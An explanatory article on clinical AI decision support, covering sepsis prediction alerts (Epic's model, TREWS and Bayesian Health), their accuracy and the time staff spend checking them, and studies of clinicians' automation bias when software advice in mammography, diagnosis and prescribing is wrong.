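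### How long antibiotics can wait

An often-repeated figure is that each hour of delay lowers survival by as much as 7.6%. A company announcement, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, applies it to sepsis in general, but the underlying study was of septic shock, the most dangerous form, in which blood pressure falls too low to supply the organs. If survival fell by 7.6 percentage points an hour, a ten-minute check would lower it by about 1.3 points. The loss is probably much smaller for a patient with normal blood pressure.

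The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* reflect this difference in their advice on when to start antibiotics in four groups of patients.

| Patient | Antibiotics |
|---|---|
| In shock, sepsis possible, probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
| Not in shock, sepsis probable or definite | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition |
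| Not in shock, sepsis possible | Investigate rapidly, then treat within 3 hours of first suspicion if the concern persists |
| Not in shock, infection unlikely | Hold off and monitor closely |

The guideline therefore allows time for a check when the diagnosis is in doubt and the patient is stable enough to wait. In the third group, it advises clinicians to use that time to judge whether an infection or something else explains the illness. It also advises them to keep looking for other causes after the first dose of antibiotics and to stop the drugs if they find one, so part of the check can take place after treatment starts.

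The panel rated the evidence for all four groups as very low certainty, so a doctor has little reason to treat the third hour as a sharp cutoff. The physician Kathryn Pendleton told CHEST Physician that the campaign had "backed off a bit" from insisting on antibiotics within the first hour. However, the University of Maryland's *UMEM Educational Pearls* lists the timing rules among the parts that haven't changed since 2021.

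### One alert from score to first dose

Hospital software can calculate a sepsis score for every patient from the electronic record, as often as every 15 minutes, and send an alert when the score passes a threshold. The following timeline is invented, but its steps are ordinary. The patient is a 70-year-old woman who had a hip replacement three days ago.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A nurse records a temperature of 38.3°C and a fast pulse |
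| 14:15 | The software updates the score, which passes the threshold, and an alert appears in the record |
| 14:40 | The nurse opens the alert, looks at the patient and calls the doctor |
| 15:00 | The doctor arrives and spends 15 minutes examining her and reading the notes |
| 15:15 | The doctor takes blood and orders a chest X-ray |
| 16:00 | The first results and the X-ray are ready |
| 16:10 | The doctor decides that pneumonia with sepsis is likely and orders an antibiotic |
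| 16:45 | The nurse gives the first dose |

A clot in the lungs could cause the fast pulse and mild fever, and so could blood loss from the operation combined with an unrelated infection. The doctor listens to the chest, looks at the wound and checks whether the patient is confused. The blood tests check the cell count, signs of organ damage and lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. SCCM warns against using any single test to rule sepsis in or out, so she has to weigh the findings together.

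The first dose comes two and a half hours after the alert, but the doctor spends only 25 minutes examining the patient and deciding. Most of the rest is spent waiting for the nurse to see the alert, the doctor to arrive, the laboratory to finish and the drug to reach the ward. Opening the alert immediately would save 25 minutes, about twice as much as halving the time the doctor spends examining and deciding.

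If the nurse first suspected sepsis at 14:40, the antibiotic arrives two hours and five minutes later, within the three-hour limit. If the patient's blood pressure had been dangerously low, the doctor would have had to act sooner. She could have taken blood for cultures at 15:15, ordered the antibiotic straight away and read the results after the first dose.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems makes electronic health record software for a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a risk score from a patient's record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021.

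The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or two-thirds of the total. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

Most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had already received timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom an alert might have helped them treat sooner.

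Singh's team also measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Singh's team found 63%.

Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after clinicians had acted. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such an alert can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor any extra time.

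Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, a spokesperson said the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. The company also pointed out that the Michigan team had used a low threshold. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic recommended a higher one for senior physicians and nurses to reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms would have saved time, but a higher threshold can't catch more cases, and the model was already missing 67% of them at the lower one.

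### The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records from three hospitals. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS differed from simpler alarms by accounting for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis. It also alerted clinicians only after a sign of organ trouble, a feature based on their feedback. After an alert, clinicians entered their evaluation on a page in the patient's record.

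Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. It detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and another 20% within three hours. Although the system was well used, 27% of alerts were still unevaluated after three hours, including 11% that clinicians never evaluated.

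In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients with sepsis when a clinician had confirmed one of these alerts within three hours than when the alert had waited longer, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. This is a relative difference, so if 18 in 100 patients died after a late response, for example, about 15 in 100 died after a prompt one.

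The comparison can't show that the alert saved those lives, because TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups. The study compared prompt responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without alerts. Clinicians also didn't choose at random which alerts to confirm quickly. Freethink notes that late confirmation may be a sign of an overwhelmed team, whose patients would do worse anyway.

Suppose promptly confirming a sepsis alert does nothing for patients, but quiet wards both respond faster and have fewer deaths. Faster confirmation would then be associated with fewer deaths, even though it prevented none.

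| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet wards (12% die) | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 200 patients, 24 deaths |
| Overstretched wards (18% die) | 400 patients, 72 deaths | 600 patients, 108 deaths |
| Total | 14.0% die | 16.5% die |

Mortality is 15% lower in the group with prompt confirmation, even though prompt confirmation makes no difference on either kind of ward. The real team adjusted for as many such factors as it could, but records don't fully capture how overstretched a ward is or how ill a patient looks. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would instead hide some of the benefit of prompt confirmation.

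Hospitals could test the alert more directly by randomly assigning wards to use it or not. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, describes one such trial in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment alone doesn't show that fewer patients died.

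*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them (95% interval 9% to 29%). The review describes this as an association. Hospitals that introduce an alert often train staff and change procedures at the same time, which may account for part of the difference.

### Both systems in 2025 and 2026

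In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

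The new version was better at every site. Its area under the curve ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. With the threshold set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

These results may be somewhat too favorable, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals switched versions, so this probably didn't affect the results much. The study wasn't designed to test whether the new model saves lives.

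The work on TREWS has led to a commercial product. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the 2022 study, founded Bayesian Health, and the FDA (2026) cleared the company's Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April. The device uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data from the record, and displays a flag such as "sepsis risk high", according to Healthcare Dive. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had approved an extra payment for using the device.

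In its clearance announcement, the company states that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. This wording presents the association from the 2022 study as an effect of the alert, which the study did not establish.

The FDA has a device class for software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis. Innolitics' *SAK · Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* listed two products in June 2026. The first was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 inputs, according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. Bayesian Health says that the other cleared products need a clinician to suspect sepsis first, while its own product monitors every patient in the hospital. If Bayesian Health is right that no other continuous monitor has clearance, Epic's far more widely used model has not been cleared, although the FDA now treats sepsis alarms as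 devices.

The rules for this class allow the software to raise alarms but not to be "the sole determining factor" in assessing a patient. That restriction depends on somebody having time to assess the patient separately.

### What false alarms cost in minutes

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The average time staff spend to find one true case is the length of a check divided by the precision. If a check takes ten minutes, staff using Epic's original model at Michigan, which had 12% precision, would spend an average of 10 ÷ 0.12 = 83 minutes to find one true case, including 73 minutes checking patients without sepsis.

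The number of checks each day depends on the alert rate. If a hospital admits 100 patients a day and the software flags 18 of them, the checks take three hours and find about two cases. If an alert counts as useful only when the patient's doctors hadn't already given timely antibiotics, finding one useful alert takes 38 checks, or more than six hours.

| System and way of responding | Checks per true case | Review time at 10 minutes each |
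|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, first alert for each patient | 8 | 83 minutes |
| Epic version 1, every alert, to find sepsis in the next 4 hours | 109 | 18 hours |
| Epic version 2, first alert for each patient | 4 to 8 | 38 to 77 minutes |
| Epic version 2, every alert, to find sepsis in the next 4 hours | 24 to 69 | 4 to 11.5 hours |
| TREWS, alerts that clinicians evaluated | 2 to 3 | 26 minutes |

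The rows can't be ranked fairly because clinicians decided which TREWS alerts were right, while researchers applied fixed criteria to Epic's, and the systems caught different shares of all cases. The times for "every alert" are too high for normal practice, since a doctor who examined a patient at noon won't start over at 12:15. Still, the same software can take ten times as much of the staff's attention if it keeps alerting them about the same patient.

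Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions considerably but doesn't make any single alert more likely to be right. It could also hide a real change in the patient's condition. If a doctor correctly dismisses an alert at noon and the patient develops sepsis at three, the doctor won't get another alert until eight in the evening.

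They also mention having a bedside nurse screen patients first. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are true cases, and a nurse spends two minutes on each alert and dismisses half of the false alarms. She spends 200 minutes and passes 60 patients to the doctor, who spends ten minutes on each, or 600 minutes instead of 1,000. Total staff time falls by a fifth and the doctor's time by two-fifths. But if the nurse also dismisses two of the true cases, those patients lose their early warning, so the hospital has to measure how many true cases the screen misses.

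### How intensive care clinicians used treatment advice

A sepsis alert only identifies a patient who may need treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied software that also recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors. They reproduced a well-known model, the AI Clinician, using the records of 18,143 patients. The model sorts each patient into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations for the next four hours.

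The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients from real records. The clinicians received no advice for the first patient. For the second, they saw a written recommendation, for the third they also saw which measurements had influenced it, and for the fourth they saw five treatments ranked by the model. The team chose cases in which the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done. Nobody knew for certain which choice was right, so the study measured how people used the advice rather than whether it helped.

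Seven clinicians ignored the advice in all their decisions. They usually decided from the patient's data, then criticised the recommendation or disregarded it. One doctor dismissed a small dose of fluid as "like sprinkling water on her". The advice still made some of them doubt a decision, though they didn't change it.

The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, or agree with the treatment but change the dose. Some accepted the whole plan except its timing. One doctor wanted to start with fluids and add the vasopressor if the patient didn't respond within a couple of hours. This is a practical way to check advice that nobody can verify at the outset, because the patient's response to the fluids is evidence about whether the vasopressor is needed.

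Three clinicians either adopted the recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were of their own view. The other two always accepted at least part of it. Overall, the clinicians' choices matched the advice in 42% of the decisions in which they saw it and would have matched in 33% without it, so the advice seems to have changed few decisions outright.

The clinicians who negotiated were more open to advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable, but tended to keep to their own plan when the patient was getting worse. This is weak evidence against the FDA's claim that automation bias increases with urgency, because the participants had no deadline and worked by video call, and the cases were chosen to provoke disagreement.

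Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One would raise the patient's legs and then examine the heart with ultrasound. Raising the legs briefly sends more blood to the heart and shows whether extra fluid is likely to help. The software had neither test's result. Such checks take minutes, a delay that a patient with sepsis can usually tolerate, and they provide new evidence that rereading the software's explanation would not.

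Explanations made the software seem more useful to the clinicians but didn't noticeably increase their agreement with it. They also rated the cases as harder when they saw more of the model's reasoning. One said he had to spend extra mental energy working out why the software had emphasised a kidney measurement. The explanations always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected these results, but a longer explanation can take up clinicians' time as well as help them check a recommendation.

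In a later paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers learn too little by counting how often people accept or reject advice. A wrong diagnosis from the software could still lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. This is a fair point about sepsis alerts, since the usual first response is to look at the patient, not to start treatment. But the extra test takes staff time, and responding to a false alarm doesn't necessarily make the alarm useful.

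### Over-reliance and ignored alerts

When most alerts are false, staff are more likely to ignore them than to trust them too much. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload and alert fatigue (the tendency to stop responding after too many false alarms) as much as to the model. At a precision of 12%, a nurse who dismisses every alert is right 88% of the time, so she learns to keep dismissing them.

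Some invented figures show what each habit costs. Suppose 100 alerts include 20 true cases.

| Response | True cases treated early | Unnecessary antibiotics | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 0 | none |
| Treat every alert | 20 | 80 | none |
| Check each for 10 minutes | 18 | 20 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The third row assumes that the check correctly identifies nine in ten true cases and three in four false ones. Treating everyone reaches two more true cases than checking first, but gives antibiotics to 60 more people who don't need them, which can cause side effects and promote resistant bacteria. It may also stop doctors from looking for the real cause of a patient's illness, such as a clot or bleeding. Treating first is still better for patients in shock, because a missed case can be fatal within hours. For stable patients, the check is very useful if the hospital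 has nearly 17 hours of staff time for it.

Clinicians can also over-rely on the software by assuming that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues set their thresholds to detect 60% of cases, so the software missed 40%. At Michigan, a patient without an alert still had about a 2% chance of sepsis, half the 4% chance for patients in general, so the absence of an alert didn't come close to ruling sepsis out.

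The software is also least useful right after a patient arrives. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, but between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis at the four health systems met the criteria in that hour. A triage nurse who suspects sepsis in one of these patients would lose time by waiting for the alert.

### An early warning as extra time

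An alert can give clinicians time to reflect if it arrives before the patient is in danger. In the four health systems, the second version of Epic's sepsis model flagged patients with sepsis a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before they met the criteria for it. Wong and colleagues consider this long enough to reassess a patient, order tests or begin treatment. But clinicians often suspect sepsis before a patient meets those criteria, and the median lead over their first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures was 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

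Lead times varied widely between patients. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median lead over clinicians was 3.4 hours, but in a quarter of the true sepsis cases the software had essentially no lead, and clinicians already suspected sepsis when the alert came.

An earlier warning is also harder to check. Six hours before sepsis is obvious, the patient may have normal blood pressure, a clear chest and unremarkable blood tests, so even a careful examination may not separate a true alert from a false one. TREWS waited for signs of organ trouble before alerting, which shortened the warning time but probably made its alerts more precise and easier to confirm.

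Doctors can leave the decision open after the first visit. For a stable patient who probably has no infection, SCCM advises close monitoring without antibiotics. The doctor could ask for new measurements in an hour and write down what would change her mind, such as a falling blood pressure or a rising lactate. She would then use the lead time to gather evidence, and the second check would be quicker than the first.

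The extra time only helps if somebody opens the alert. In the TREWS hospitals, clinicians had not evaluated 47% of alerts after an hour. At Emory Healthcare, Epic's second version was typically 1.4 hours ahead of clinicians, so a one-hour delay would leave the doctor about 24 minutes of that lead.

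## Non-urgent decisions: mammogram reading and diagnosis with time to check

A doctor may have an hour or two to check a sepsis alert. A woman can safely wait days for the result of a routine screening mammogram, and many patients with a puzzling but stable illness can wait as long for a diagnosis. In experiments with cases like these, clinicians often fail to catch most of the wrong advice, which suggests that lack of time is not the main reason they accept it.

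### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

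| Readers | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader therefore got two or three of the 12 right, and a very experienced one got five or six. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that can lead to needless tests.

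The study's abstract mentions no time limit and gives no reading times, so it is hard to tell whether readers only glanced at the 12 mammograms or looked carefully and still agreed with the suggestion.

The effect would probably be a different size in a real clinic. Sánchez points out that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of software in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. With the lower error rate of real software, fewer patients would receive wrong advice, but a radiologist who had seen 300 correct suggestions in a row might trust the next one more than these readers did after ten.

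Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the team didn't compare these results with readings done without AI. If the 12 mammograms were hard, readers would have rated some of them wrongly anyway.

### Twelve minutes a case with a language model

Extra time may not help a radiologist much when she reads a mammogram, because she has little to look up, whereas a doctor working through a written case can consult guidelines and reference books. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes per case. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

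The physicians could consult ordinary reference sources and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Reviewers then scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the other group.

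These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never read its advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial in which physicians had an hour for up to six cases. They spent an average of 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 seconds without it, or roughly nine minutes either way. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case, so a shortage of time is unlikely to be the main explanation.

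All groups in the trial received training and AI advice, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice or whether the 20 hours of training helped. The earlier GPT-4 trial suggests that physicians also had trouble using good advice. They scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Comparing diagnoses made with and without AI advice can greatly change the estimate of how often wrong advice misleads physicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 56.9% of physicians' diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion when they could see it, and 40.4% did when they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and many of the physicians who seemed to follow the AI would probably have made the same mistake without it.

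### Ear infections and experience

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) did measure how people performed without AI support. In Sweden, 181 primary care doctors and 78 medical students looked at photographs of 21 eardrums and classified each as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection. Doctors who mistake fluid for an acute infection may prescribe antibiotics that the child doesn't need.

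Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the same photographs in a new order, now with probabilities from a fictitious AI. These favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the probabilities had opposite effects on the two sets of photographs.

| Clinical experience | Correct when the AI was right, alone → with AI | Correct when the AI was wrong, alone → with AI |
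|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |
| Everyone | 67% → 83% | 41% → 25% |

The paper states that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Its own figures contradict this, since these doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, more than in any other group. The conclusion seems to come from their score of 0.9 for automation bias, where values above 1 are supposed to mean that the AI misled people.

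That score appears to be the number of correct first answers that people abandoned after wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. Across all participants, this gives 174 ÷ 148 = 1.2, which matches the published figure. The experienced doctors' score of 0.9 therefore means that they gave up 9 correct answers for every 10 they kept, or 47%. Medical students scored 1.4 and gave up 58%, so experience helped somewhat but gave little protection.

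Altogether, participants abandoned 174 (54%) of the 322 correct answers that the AI contradicted. These negative consultations made up only 3% of all aided answers, because the AI was wrong about so few photographs. The 7% for pathologists is also a share of all aided answers.

Some people would have changed their answers anyway. Participants also dropped about 9% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them, though this figure is rough because the paper's counts for those photographs don't quite match its percentages. The three misleading photographs were also harder, so people were probably less sure of their first answers.

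The Swedish results also help interpret the mammogram study. With AI, the Swedish participants were right 83% of the time when it was right and 25% when it was wrong. That gap of 58 points is close to the 60-point gap among inexperienced mammogram readers. But 26 of the 58 points were there before participants saw the AI's advice, because the three photographs it got wrong were harder. Correct advice then raised accuracy by 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 16. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study were also harder than the rest, those suggestions lowered accuracy by less than the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% implies.

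Each photograph stayed on the screen for only 30 seconds, but the participants had no notes to read and had seen the same eardrum a few minutes earlier.

### When checking means doing the work again

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would raise the number of errors to about 25. This increase is much smaller than the falls in the mammogram study, partly because it measures something different.

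Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had mostly expected it in people who monitor a system while doing something else. Lyell and Coiera conclude that the bias depends on how much mental effort a decision takes. Their evidence has gaps because few of the studies they reviewed tested whether people did significantly worse than a control group.

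A doctor can check a warning about a penicillin allergy by reading one line of the record and asking the patient. To check a BI-RADS category suggested by software, a radiologist has to read the mammogram, as she would without the software. If she can't tell the suggested category from the alternative, ten more minutes won't make the suggestion easier to verify. Extra time helps when there is more information to find, such as an old letter or a missing test result.

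Sánchez uses a similar idea to explain why AI has done better in some tasks than others. In breast screening and colonoscopy, software marks a spot that the clinician can inspect with little effort. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as reaching it. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis because no trial has tested it.

A study with a commercial mammography tool fits the idea fairly well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with the tool. When the tool marked something harmless, readers could look at the mark and dismiss it, and they correctly cleared 39% of these women, compared with 21% when they read alone. But when the tool missed a cancer, readers had no mark to inspect, and they found only 39% of those cancers, compared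 with 71% when they read alone.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' gaze paused slightly less often on the missed cancers, at 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time. The changes were small enough that readers were still looking, but they may have stopped expecting to find anything.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which wrong decision support raised omission errors by 28.7% and commission errors by 56.9%. The researchers expected more of these errors in complex prescribing tasks than in simple ones, but complexity made no difference. However, a complex prescription may be no harder to check if its error is still a wrong dose that a reference book would reveal.

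Explanations don't necessarily make advice easier to verify either. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians ten old COVID-19 cases each, with predictions of whether the patient needed hospital care and three kinds of explanation. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but they still agreed with 86% on average. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors did during the pandemic, which wasn't always the best choice. The correct predictions also always came first, which may have built trust.

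### The patient's time and the working day

A doctor may have only half a minute for a decision that could medically wait a week. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. Radiologists read this quickly because they have many mammograms to read and few show cancer, not because the patients' health requires it.

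If a screening service added one minute to every reading, 1,000 mammograms would take nearly 17 more hours of radiologists' time, and only about six of the 1,000 women would have a cancer to find. Those hours might be more useful elsewhere, for example in seeing women with symptoms sooner.

Software could also free some time for checking. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading work and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

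At 30 seconds a reading, 1,000 women would need 2,000 standard readings, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. Cutting that by 44% leaves 1,120 readings and saves 7 hours and 20 minutes. If the service spent all the saved time on the remaining readings, each could take about 54 seconds. A service that bought the software because it was short of radiologists would be more likely to use the saved time to clear its backlog, which would leave each reading at 30 seconds.

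Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the factors that affect automation bias, or reliance on wrong automated advice. The Pakistani trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, also lists busy clinics, long shifts and financial pressure to work fast as background, but the trial did not test them. The prescribing experiment found no effect of interruptions, which are a large part of a busy day.

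None of the experiments in this section compared a long reading list with a short one. Dratsch expects a problem in screening because the work is "repetitive and highly standardized". This is plausible, since a reader on her ninetieth normal mammogram of the morning may well look less carefully, with or without software. But the size of any added effect from AI is unknown.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

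One way to make people use the time they have is to have them commit to an answer before they see the advice. The ear infection study is discouraging: participants first diagnosed every eardrum themselves, but still abandoned 54% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. However, they had gone through all 21 photographs before the AI appeared, and then saw them again in a different order, so some may have forgotten their first answers and had little reason to defend them.

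*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports a better result. Clinicians working on difficult kidney cases rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. However, this was a milder test of whether AI advice leads clinicians to abandon correct answers, because the cases were so hard that few first answers were correct, and the researchers hadn't planted errors in the advice.

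When readers answer before seeing the AI's output, that output may also reassure them instead of prompting a second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

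The time added by answering before seeing the software's suggestion depends on how the clinician would otherwise have worked. In the experiment with sick aliens, people without a timer took only three seconds longer per puzzle when they answered first. A radiologist who reads every mammogram in full anyway loses almost no time by recording her rating before the suggestion appears. If the hospital bought the software so that she could skim the mammograms labeled normal, she no longer saves that time when she has to answer first.

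A further benefit may be that the clinician keeps up her own skill, which she needs to check recommendations. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

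A second clinician could give an independent opinion, but only if she hasn't seen the software's advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A colleague who passes on the software's wrong answer as her own view would therefore be about as misleading as the software.

### Pauses and warning lights

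A forced pause makes the clinician wait some seconds before accepting a recommendation. The closest evidence comes from the exam-prediction experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which making participants wait an extra 15 seconds raised the share of reversed predictions they rejected by 19 percentage points.

If a pause worked as well in a clinic, the waiting time needed to catch each extra error would depend on how often the software is wrong. At an error rate of 10%, adding 15 seconds to every case would catch one more error in about 53 cases, or 13 minutes of waiting. At 1%, it would take about 526 cases and more than two hours. The gain could easily be smaller, because a doctor may not spend the pause thinking about the case. In the ear infection study, people had to spend 30 seconds on each photograph and still dropped correct answers.

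Dratsch suggests several other measures, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the mammogram study. Software could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach users how the system reasons, and clinicians could be made to feel accountable for their decisions. Goddard and colleagues list similar measures. The results so far are modest. The fictitious AI in Sweden did show probabilities, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. According to the 2017 prescribing study, measures to encourage verification had produced "little success".

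A more recent trial used cues to direct physicians' attention to the advice that most needed it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each piece of advice, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The ratings came from three other language models.

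Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because the trial tested both cues together, it can't show whether the traffic light or the reminder about accuracy raised the scores.

A doctor can read a traffic light in a second, so it takes far less of their time than a pause on every case. The hospital has to run three more models and know how often they are wrong. Errors planted by researchers may be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes by itself. If all the models share a gap in their knowledge, the light will be green for the wrong answer, and a doctor with a week to decide will have even less reason to look again.
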